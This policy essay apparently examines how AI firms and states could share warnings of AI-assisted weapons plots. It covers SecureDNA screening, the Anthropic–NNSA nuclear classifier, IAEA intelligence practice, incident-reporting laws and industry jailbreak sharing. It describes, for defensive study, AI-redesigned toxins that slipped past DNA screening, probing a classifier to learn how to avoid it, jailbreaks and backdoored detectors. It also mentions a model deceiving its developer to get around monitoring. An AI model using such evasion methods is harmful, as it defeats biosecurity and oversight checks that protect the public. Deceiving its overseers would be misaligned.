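1. B disguises its three numbers and sends the results to C. C does the same with its own three numbers and sends the results to B.
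2. Each country applies its own key to the numbers it has received, so that every entry now carries both disguises.
3. They send these results back in the original order and look for numbers that appear on both lists.

| Whose entry | Original number (secret) | After the owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| B | 10 | 13 | 40 |
| B | 12 | 36 | **18** |
| C | 7 | 28 | 3 |
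| C | 11 | 29 | 43 |
| C | 12 | 14 | **18** |

The number 18 appears on both lists, so the countries have one address in common. Each knows which of its own entries produced the match. With a divisor as small as 47, either side could find the other's key by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers too large for present computers to do this.

This would work well for the problem of false alarms. B could check its 5,000 or so flagged users against C's orders without giving C the whole list. Even if a tenth of the innocent users also appeared in C's orders, C would not learn who the other nine tenths were.

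The mathematics doesn't prevent a government from submitting a dishonest list, though. A government could add its own spies to its list and find out which of them the other side is watching. It could also leave out people it wants to protect. The two sides could limit the length of the lists or have an independent body approve each entry, but that body would then see the names.

The entries also have to match exactly. If the man used different e-mail addresses, or if B records addresses and C records names, the comparison finds nothing. A match proves only that the same address appears in both states' records. Someone then has to ask for the underlying records and investigate, and the restrictions of classification and originator control apply again. The technique can still help two governments identify when such a request is worth making.

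### Screening DNA orders in secret

A DNA supplier faces a related problem when it checks an order against a list of dangerous sequences. The order may be the customer's trade secret, and the list may be hazardous to disclose. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system designed to keep both secret.

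The obvious method would be to scramble the order and the list in the same way and compare the results. That isn't secure, because there are few enough short DNA sequences for a computer to scramble them all and see which ones match. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key, which neither the supplier nor the operator of the database holds:

1. The people who maintain the list cut each dangerous sequence into short pieces and scramble them with the help of separate key servers. The database receives only the scrambled pieces.
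2. When an order arrives, the supplier's software cuts it up too and masks each piece with a random value.
3. The key servers apply the secret key to the masked pieces without being able to read them. The supplier's software then removes the mask, which leaves the scrambled pieces.
4. The software sends these to the database, which looks for exact matches and returns a verdict of accepted, alert or denied.
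5. The database also returns a signed and dated record, so the supplier can later prove that it screened the order.

No single server has the whole key. In Baum and colleagues' example, five servers each hold a share, and any three can do the work together. The servers regularly renew their shares, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the next renewal. They also limit the number of requests, which stops anyone from reconstructing the list through endless guesses. In principle the servers could be in different countries, so that no government alone could read the orders or the list.

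Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter sequences from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, totalling 67 million letters of DNA. The system denied 0.41% of them. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it had matched. The researchers estimate that the system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide, which is few enough for people to check. Laboratories with permission to work on a dangerous organism can attach a digital token to their order so that the system lets it through.

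These results come from the system's own developers, and a low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many dangerous orders a system would miss. A separate test used sequences from every species on the American, European and Australia Group control lists to check that it caught known hazards. (The Australia Group is a set of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials.)

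Encouragingly, the collaboration included researchers from American, European and Chinese institutions, and it took no government money so that it could stay neutral. The software labels hazards by region so that each supplier can follow its own country's rules. Rival governments could therefore use the same system without first agreeing on one legal list of hazards.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a weakness in how the system's components verified one another's identity, which a later version of the software fixed. When they raised the secrecy of the system's hazard list with the SecureDNA team, the team replied that public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters most for the few newly discovered hazards, which governments would also be most reluctant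 to share by ordinary means.

SecureDNA can't help if a supplier refuses to screen. A denial goes to the supplier, who still has to decide whether to question the customer, cancel the order or call the police, so it doesn't amount to an international warning. The system also depends on what its maintainers have put on the list, including the variants they have predicted. Baum and colleagues expect AI tools that design new proteins to make the system gradually less effective.

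### Giving sensitive data to some people and not others

Microsoft was already studying this problem when that warning appeared. In the autumn of 2023, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, began testing whether AI could redesign a toxic protein so that screening software no longer recognised it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* likens this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. They used open-source software to design thousands of variants of ricin that kept the protein's structure but changed its sequence. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, helped them test the variants against existing screening systems, which failed to catch them.

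The team had a finding that suppliers urgently needed and attackers could use. It borrowed a procedure from cybersecurity, in which researchers tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. Jacob Beal, who worked on the fix, asked whom the group could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told.

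Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the work began. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* reports that the patches greatly improved detection of variants likely to keep their function. The designs existed only on a computer, so the study tested the software and did not establish that the redesigned toxins would work.

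*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a harder test of the patched software, checking whether four tools could recognise short pieces of 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers also cite laboratory work on harmless proteins, suggesting that current design software may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the patched tools. They expect this protection to weaken as the design software improves.

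The team did not publish its most sensitive data. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a tiered access system run with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. The system sorts data and code into tiers by hazard, starting with low-risk summaries. Researchers requesting access must state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Wittmann and colleagues also used IBBIS to control access to the data from their follow-up.

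Governments could use a similar arrangement for technical findings, giving all partners a summary and a few named laboratories the details. This would be too slow for warnings of an attack, and it relies on credentials, which are a poor guide to intentions. The scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases had real training and often the backing of real institutions, so at least some might have passed a credentials check. A committee serving both the United States and China would have to agree on which military or state laboratories counted as legitimate, and it could not take the data back after a mistake.

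Most suppliers don't need the data, only software that catches the redesigned sequences. Microsoft says the patches were distributed to DNA synthesis companies worldwide, and a supplier can install one without studying the redesigned toxins.

### Sharing a detector in place of the knowledge behind it

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, applied the same idea to conversations with a chatbot. The NNSA knows which questions suggest that somebody is working on a bomb, but much of that knowledge is secret, and Anthropic has to protect the privacy of the users whose conversations it holds.

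The agency began by testing whether Claude would give away dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests started in April 2024, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment before. After a year of testing, the two sides built a classifier for nuclear conversations. Anthropic describes how they did it:

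1. The agency wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed the company's staff to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. The company generated artificial test prompts, some harmless and some concerning, and ran the classifier on them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
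4. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic adjusted it and the two sides repeated the process.

The agency never had to reveal its most sensitive knowledge, and the company never had to hand over a real conversation. The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

These figures don't show that false alarms would be rare enough for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Together, they imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100 would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on those 80.

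The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of its real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is a useful check, but a limited one, because the testers were deliberately writing the kind of suspicious questions that a careful weapons engineer would avoid.

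Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the agency. A government could go further and give a finished detector to companies in another country. Those companies would not need the list of warning signs. However, a detector built for one company's users might work less well for another company's users, particularly in other languages.

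A hostile receiver could work out some of the detector's warning signs, and how to avoid them, by sending it enough questions and watching which ones set off an alarm. The supplier could prevent this by keeping the detector on its own computers and limiting the number of requests, but the supplier might then see the other country's conversations. The receiver would also have to trust that the detector did only what the supplier claimed. Bucknall and colleagues warn that rivals could hide backdoors in jointly developed systems, and a detector with a backdoor might ignore the supplier's own agents.

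Even a detector that does what its supplier claims can only flag that a conversation looks like weapons work. Someone in the receiving country still has to identify the user, decide whether there is an innocent explanation and, if there isn't, persuade the police to act on an alarm that the foreign supplier may refuse to explain.

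## Why do states hold back?

Police who get an unexplained warning from abroad will ask where it came from, which is often what the sender wants to hide. Arresting a plotter too soon after he confides in a friend can expose the friend as an informant. Intelligence services call the people, devices and techniques they need to protect "sources and methods". A good source may supply dozens of warnings, so a service that exposes a source to stop a minor plot could miss a major plot later.

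In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal that another state has broken the rules, but fear showing how they found out. They think international organisations sometimes help more by keeping secrets than by increasing transparency, which scholars had long seen as their main contribution. A state can give its evidence to an organisation that keeps secrets, which then checks the evidence and acts on it without showing it to everyone else.

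A state has reason to share a warning if the harm it can expect to prevent is greater than the harm from exposing its source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct warning has a 10% chance of preventing an attack that would do 100 units of harm. The warning would prevent 10 units of harm on average (0.1 × 100), but losing the source would do 15, so the state stays silent. An intermediary can matter if it brings the expected harm from exposure below 10 units without making the warning less likely to work.

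Now suppose an intermediary passes on the warning without the details that point to the source. The police have less information, so the chance of preventing the attack falls to 8%, but the harm from exposure falls to 4. The warning is worth 8, so the state sends it.

| How the state warns (invented numbers) | Chance it changes the outcome | Loss averted | Value of the warning | Cost of exposure | Decision |
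|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 15 | Stay silent |
| Through an intermediary | 0.08 | 100 | 8 | 4 | Warn |
| Through an intermediary, about an attack abroad that the state counts at 40% | 0.08 | 40 | 3.2 | 4 | Stay silent |

The intermediary can be useful even if it sometimes leaks. If a direct warning always exposes the source, a loss of 15 units, and using the intermediary takes 1 unit of staff time, then an average total loss of 4 units means that the intermediary leaks one warning in five (0.2 × 15 + 1 = 4). The state would still gain from using it if it leaked 46% of the warnings.

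The last row of the table is less encouraging, because an intermediary can't change how much a government cares about the victims. The government with the information may care less about a foreign city than about one of its own. But a contagious virus could spread to its own people, so it is probably more willing to warn others about a virus than about a nerve agent attack far away.

Officials also don't weigh the risks and benefits of sharing information equally. They face penalties for revealing too much, whereas nobody may ever find out that a warning they withheld would have worked.

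### Intelligence and the nuclear inspectors

The best evidence on intermediaries comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors mainly visited sites that governments had declared. After the war they learned that Iraq had hidden a huge weapons programme. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) describes how the agency then focused more on finding secret activities and relied more on information from outsiders. Most of this information was public, but some came from member states' intelligence services. The agency also set up a system to process, evaluate and protect what it received.

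In February 1993, Hans Blix, the director of the International Atomic Energy Agency, showed the agency's board American satellite photographs suggesting that North Korea was concealing nuclear waste. The board demanded an inspection, and North Korea refused. Showing the photographs also gave other governments some idea of what American satellites could see.

Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence that states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that strengthening the agency's ability to protect intelligence led states to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities. Deterrence is a plausible reason for the reduction, since a government has less reason to build a secret plant if its rivals can report it to inspectors without exposing their spies.

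The effect on facilities is harder to establish than the effect on sharing. The Cold War ended and inspectors gained wider powers around the time the agency was improving its secrecy, and either change could have discouraged states from building in secret. The count also leaves out any plant that nobody suspected. But more tips should normally produce more suspicions, so a fall in suspected facilities is some evidence that states were building fewer.

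Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that secrecy gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence, because they choose what to tell the agency. A government could report a rival's hidden plant and say nothing about an ally's. Even if the agency assessed every tip honestly, it could end up investigating only that government's rivals. Other members would have to accept this without seeing the evidence.

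Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that inspectors and intelligence services need each other. The services are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. He considers intelligence sharing critical to arms control, but warns that it creates risks for both the inspecting body and the services.

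The main risk to the agency is that governments stop believing it. Hibbs writes that states degrade photographs before handing them over, which makes the pictures harder to authenticate. In 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a graph of nuclear weapon calculations to the Associated Press. People in Vienna, where the agency is based, speculated that the officials wanted to prevent a negotiated settlement. Russian diplomats were already calling the agency's methods "intelligence-driven", and Iran's ambassador told the agency's board that Western countries were looking for a way into other states' national security affairs.

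The agency's best defence is that it can reject the intelligence it receives. According to Hibbs, its director Mohamed ElBaradei concluded in 2003 that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine, although the United States was about to go to war over Iraq's alleged weapons. His successor, Yukiya Amano, later judged intelligence on Iran to be authentic and published his findings. An organisation that only forwarded messages about AI misuse could not make such judgements, so its credibility would depend entirely on the states that sent the messages.

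Two former agency officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, think the agency should be more open about how it handles such material. Jenkins quotes them in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* as calling the lack of a transparent process a structural weakness. A Washington Institute analysis supports giving the agency its own intelligence capability, and predicts that some intelligence officials will object that sharing more with it would endanger their sources. These positions are partly compatible, because the agency could publish the standards it uses to check a document without revealing who supplied it.

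The agency's experience is good evidence that states share more with a body that can keep secrets. It is weaker evidence that such a body could stop a plot in time, because a nuclear plant stays in one place for years, which makes it much easier to investigate than a suspicious chatbot user.

### Test results that help a rival

Even the bare result of a dangerous-capability test can be useful to a rival. Suppose testers find that a model becomes far better at weapons-related chemistry when it can use a certain kind of software. A safety official would conclude that developers should restrict that combination, but a weapons engineer would learn from the same result that it was worth trying.

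Safety research can also improve models in general. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This makes models better behaved but also more useful. A country in the lead may worry that joint research would help its rival catch up, even if both sides want safer models.

Tests can expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Similarly, a realistic study of biological attacks might have to include which diseases the country couldn't detect or treat.

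One way around this is to confirm a specific claim without investigating everything about the model. Bucknall and colleagues contrast finding out what data a model was trained on, which could reveal a great deal, with checking a claim that it was trained on a particular dataset. A government that tested a model for weapons risks might report only that the model had crossed an agreed threshold. The state receiving the report would then have to trust the test or find a way to check it.

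Rival states have agreed before on how much they may see of each other, but they left the agreement when relations worsened. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first. The treaty had been in force for 18 years when the United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of violations. Russia left the following year.

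Secrecy may also protect information for less time than governments hope. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, and argues that important AI ideas would leak even under similar security. When models are already on public sale, a rival often doesn't need a spy because it can test them through an ordinary account.

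### Keeping foreigners away from the strongest models

Governments can try to prevent such tests by controlling who uses the models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the company then needed official permission before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, adds that the restriction covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for all customers.

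The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Amazon said it had found a way to give Fable the abilities of Mythos, which experts considered exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, known flaws. It said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

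If Anthropic was right about the flaws, cutting off foreigners' access protected very little. The government may have known more, but it gave the company few details. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes Anthropic as saying it had received only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. Governments' reluctance to share information extended even to the domestic company that had to fix the problem.

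The department eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report that, in return, Anthropic promised to deal proactively with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, but it said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

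This dispute was about hacking, but it matters for monitoring weapons plots because the same models can also answer questions about biology and chemistry. Earlier American export controls focused on the chips and tools behind AI, according to LBC. A rule against all foreign nationals affects allies as well as rivals, including any foreign AI institute that wants to test a model's safeguards. Lawyers also questioned whether the government could use export controls this way.

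A more selective rule would do less damage. From 26 June, Anthropic could release Mythos to organisations that the government had approved. Under such a rule, officials could approve allied testers while still keeping the model from people they don't trust. The rule wouldn't help with a rival's testers, whom officials are least likely to approve.

### Limits that look like traps

A government may refuse even a harmless proposal if it distrusts the country that made it. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in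 one country's technological lead.

The same suspicion could arise over open-weight models. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, so Beijing might see an American proposal to restrict them as an attack on Chinese competitors. If China asked American developers to explain how their safeguards worked, American officials might suspect it of trying to copy the technology. Either proposal would affect the competition, even if it were a sincere attempt to stop terrorists.

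This distrust has some basis. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use international standard-setting to advance their own interests. A common standard for filters, for instance, could favour countries whose companies already meet it. Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on what a safeguard must achieve and letting each country choose how to achieve it.

Accusations about weapons programmes are harder to deal with. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. The US government says that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, but both countries deny it. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine, and the United States denied it.

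When states distrust each other, a genuine warning can look like an accusation. If American officials told Russia that a scientist at a Russian institute was asking a chatbot about dangerous viruses, Russia might assume the Americans were collecting evidence against it. If they also asked for the scientist's employment records, Russia would have good reason to suspect a trap. The Biological Weapons Convention offers little help because states never agreed on a protocol for verifying compliance with it.

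Governments could remove some of the reasons to hold back by agreeing that a warning isn't an allegation against the receiving state and doesn't oblige it to open its laboratories. They would probably still withhold cases that involved a state institute. Warnings about independent terrorists should be easier to share. The United States and China have agreed to act jointly against money laundering through cryptocurrency, according to Bucknall and colleagues, which shows that they can cooperate against criminals while remaining rivals.

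Boudreaux and colleagues are less hopeful about broader agreements. They believe the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what would keep relations stable. States may be able to cooperate against terrorists sooner, because that requires only a common enemy.

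### Laws, privacy and company secrets

Even a willing government may lack the legal power to share information. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prevents the online services it covers from volunteering the content of private messages to the authorities. The Act makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but a slow weapons plot may not qualify. Such a plot may also fall outside OpenAI's own rule on imminent threats. The European Union restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval.

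Police can get evidence from another country through formal requests for legal assistance, but these often take months. The police usually also have to explain what they are investigating, which is difficult when the only evidence is a suspicious conversation.

Privacy laws can hinder cooperation, but they also protect the innocent people who trigger most alarms from foreign governments that might keep their names for years or use them for other purposes. Legislators could permit disclosure for a short list of weapons-related threats, require a person to review each case first, and limit what the receiving government may do with the name. Governments could also use cryptographic matching to find out whether they have a suspect in common before either asks for personal data.

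Companies have their own reasons to withhold information. If a developer discloses how many dangerous requests got through its filters, other developers can learn from the failure, but customers may leave and competitors may use the figures in their advertising. DNA suppliers have to protect their customers' trade secrets, and a more responsible supplier that shares information with governments might lose customers to one that promises to share nothing.

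In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson extend their 2019 argument to commercially sensitive information. They argue that an international organisation with an effective confidentiality system can use companies' secrets, as well as governments', in an investigation without making them public. Their evidence comes from war crimes, trade disputes and foreign investment as well as nuclear weapons, so the argument doesn't depend on one agency.

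Confidentiality would do less to ease developers' fear of legal trouble. A developer that reports a dangerous conversation creates a record of its model's part in it, which a victim's lawyers might later request. Governments could encourage prompt reporting by limiting the use of these reports in court. If the limits were too broad, though, companies could escape responsibility for carelessness by reporting it. A reasonable compromise would protect the report itself but let victims sue over the underlying conduct.

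### Should anyone help a rival?

A sceptic could object to the aim even if all these difficulties can be solved. A warning lets a rival avoid a disaster that would have weakened it, and may also show it what the sender can detect. Advice on safeguards could help the rival's companies sell their models to customers who previously thought them unsafe. Hatz also cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investments can increase the overall danger by encouraging competitors to release less mature systems sooner.

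The objection is strongest when the rival itself is running a weapons programme, since its scientists could use any shared warning signs to avoid detection. It is weaker for terrorists and contagious diseases, because the damage could spread beyond the rival's country. For example, a group that learned in China how to make a virus could attack the United States.

Past nuclear safety assistance offers some evidence on whether rivals can help each other without losing too much. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American assistance to the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. According to Hatz's summary of his 2024 study, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A basic explanation can be enough for simple technology, but more complex systems require engineers to work together closely, and each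 side then risks exposing sensitive information.

The United States needed little contact with the Soviet Union to tell it about locks for nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. Later cooperation required much more. After the Cold War, American and Russian laboratories worked together to improve the protection of Russian nuclear material, and visitors learned something about how the other side's laboratories operated. A similar exchange between American and Chinese laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations of Chinese espionage.

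These cases only partly answer the sceptic. A lock makes an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely, but it may also make a government more confident about moving its weapons or keeping them ready to fire. The United States shared the idea anyway because it expected to be safer overall. Governments would have to make a similar judgement about AI safeguards. Ding's findings suggest starting with what one side can explain in a message, such as a description of a suspicious pattern of use. Building a detector together would require far more trust.

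In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union did more than exchange messages. They had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because it doubted it could check Soviet compliance. The Americans wanted to place a cable in the ground near each explosion and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements from farther away.

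The two countries tried both methods on each other's explosions. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. In 1990 the governments agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force. The rules allowed devices that kept the measuring equipment from picking up information about a weapon's design. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping progress on arms control.

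Rivals therefore measured one of their most secret activities while protecting the details they cared about most. It helped that relations were improving and each side had months to prepare its site. A warning about a terrorist would arrive without notice, and the sender might not know which detail could reveal its source. The experiment is a better precedent for joint tests of AI safeguards, where governments can agree in advance on the prompts, the equipment and what each side may record. They could also practise warnings with an invented plot, to find out before a real informant was at risk whether the receiving police had enough information to act.

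## What do companies, AI institutes and allied governments already share?

A warning about a weapons plot would often start with the AI company whose model the plotter used, then go to that company's government and then to the country at risk. Parts of this route already exist. Companies tell one another about weaknesses in their models, some laws require them to report serious incidents, and government testers in allied countries compare results. Most of this sharing is voluntary, and it is much more about what models can do than about the people who misuse them.

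### From one company to another

Developers share information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023. In June 2026 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks to national security and public safety, including CBRN weapons.

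The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A vulnerability is a flaw in a model or its safeguards, such as a working jailbreak. A threat is an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and companies may share details of who is behind it. Capabilities of concern are dangerous things a model can do, such as helping develop a CBRN weapon.

A man who patiently asks a chatbot about viruses doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. If he used a jailbreak, the company could share the jailbreak and perhaps what it knew about him. If he only asked ordinary questions and got some answers, the Forum's published description doesn't make clear whether the agreement covers him. Companies can still warn each other in other ways, as Anthropic did after it found the platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude.

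The agreement also limits what the receiving company may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving filters, testing models and monitoring. The list does not include passing the information to the police or a government. The company that first noticed a suspect can presumably still report him, but a second company that recognised him from a shared description might have to ask the first company before doing so, much as intelligence services do under originator control.

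Little is public about how much the companies have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, mentions collections of jailbreaks and reports concrete safety improvements, including better safety protocols. The members also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for biological questions that could serve either research or an attack. The update does not give the number of exchanges or describe any weapons case. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in presenting its own programme well, but its account of exchanging jailbreaks is believable because a company can share one without revealing anything about its customers, and jailbreaks that work on one model often work on others.

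The Forum planned to extend information sharing to other frontier developers first. In May 2026, it was still exploring how to share information with governments.

#### Do competition laws get in the way?

Competitors that share information privately risk breaking antitrust law, which bars companies from agreeing not to compete. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed US bill meant to keep this risk from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

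American antitrust officials mostly doubt that companies need special protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. In 2014 the two agencies told companies that they could normally share technical signs of a cyberattack, as long as they didn't share information like prices and business plans.

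The officials seem to be right about jailbreaks and warning signs of weapons work. This information closely resembles what the 2014 statement allowed, and the Forum's members had been exchanging it for more than a year. An agreement to delay a dangerous model would be much riskier, because the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements between competitors about when to release products.

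### From a company to its government

Developers can report to the US government voluntarily, and many already have their own channels to it, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a congressional subcommittee. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, also asked for clear rules on when information companies volunteer might become public.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure,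 or a breach of fundamental rights.

A code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines for the developers that sign it. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, but the duty to report also applies to developers that don't sign.

California was the first US state to pass a law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death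 or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the bill behind the final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), this period starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. The bill defines an incident as California does.

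| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incidents that lead to death or other serious harm | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority |
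| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority |

#### Thwarted plots fall outside the rules

The American laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This includes incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. But a developer has to file a report only if such a risk has led to harm, or in a few other situations, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

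If the AI company in the four-country plot were based in California, these laws as they stand would not require it to report the man to anyone. It closed his account before anyone was hurt, so there was no critical safety incident, and the 24-hour deadline applies only to such incidents. The EU rule also depends on harm.

Even after an attack, a developer could argue that the American definition did not apply, because it excludes information that anyone could have found in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Old textbooks and scientific papers contain a great deal of information about weapons, so the company might claim that its model had added nothing. Investigators would then have to determine how much the model had helped the attacker, which is hard to measure even in a controlled trial.

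The Forum thinks near misses should be shared through voluntary channels. It argues that broad reporting duties would produce so many reports that the important ones would be hard to find, and that companies would share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange could trigger a legal duty. The first argument is sound, because nearly all the accounts a classifier flags would probably belong to innocent people.

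But voluntary reporting also has a poor record. OpenAI reported none of the users who, according to the Wall Street Journal, had asked about biological weapons. A narrower duty to report could apply only after a human reviewer had found credible signs that someone was trying to make a weapon. This would produce far fewer reports than a duty based on automatic flags, while still requiring the company to do more than close the account.

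#### Where a report can go next

California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't list foreign governments, so a warning for another country would probably have to go through the federal government, which the law doesn't require to forward it. The New York bill allows its office to send reports to "other governmental entities" but doesn't define the term. The EU's arrangement is more international because the AI Office works for a union of 27 countries.

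Other governments can learn more from what developers publish. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025. California now requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish such a framework, along with a summary of their tests for catastrophic risks when they release a new model. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, and the redactions are likely to include what a foreign weapons expert would most want to see.

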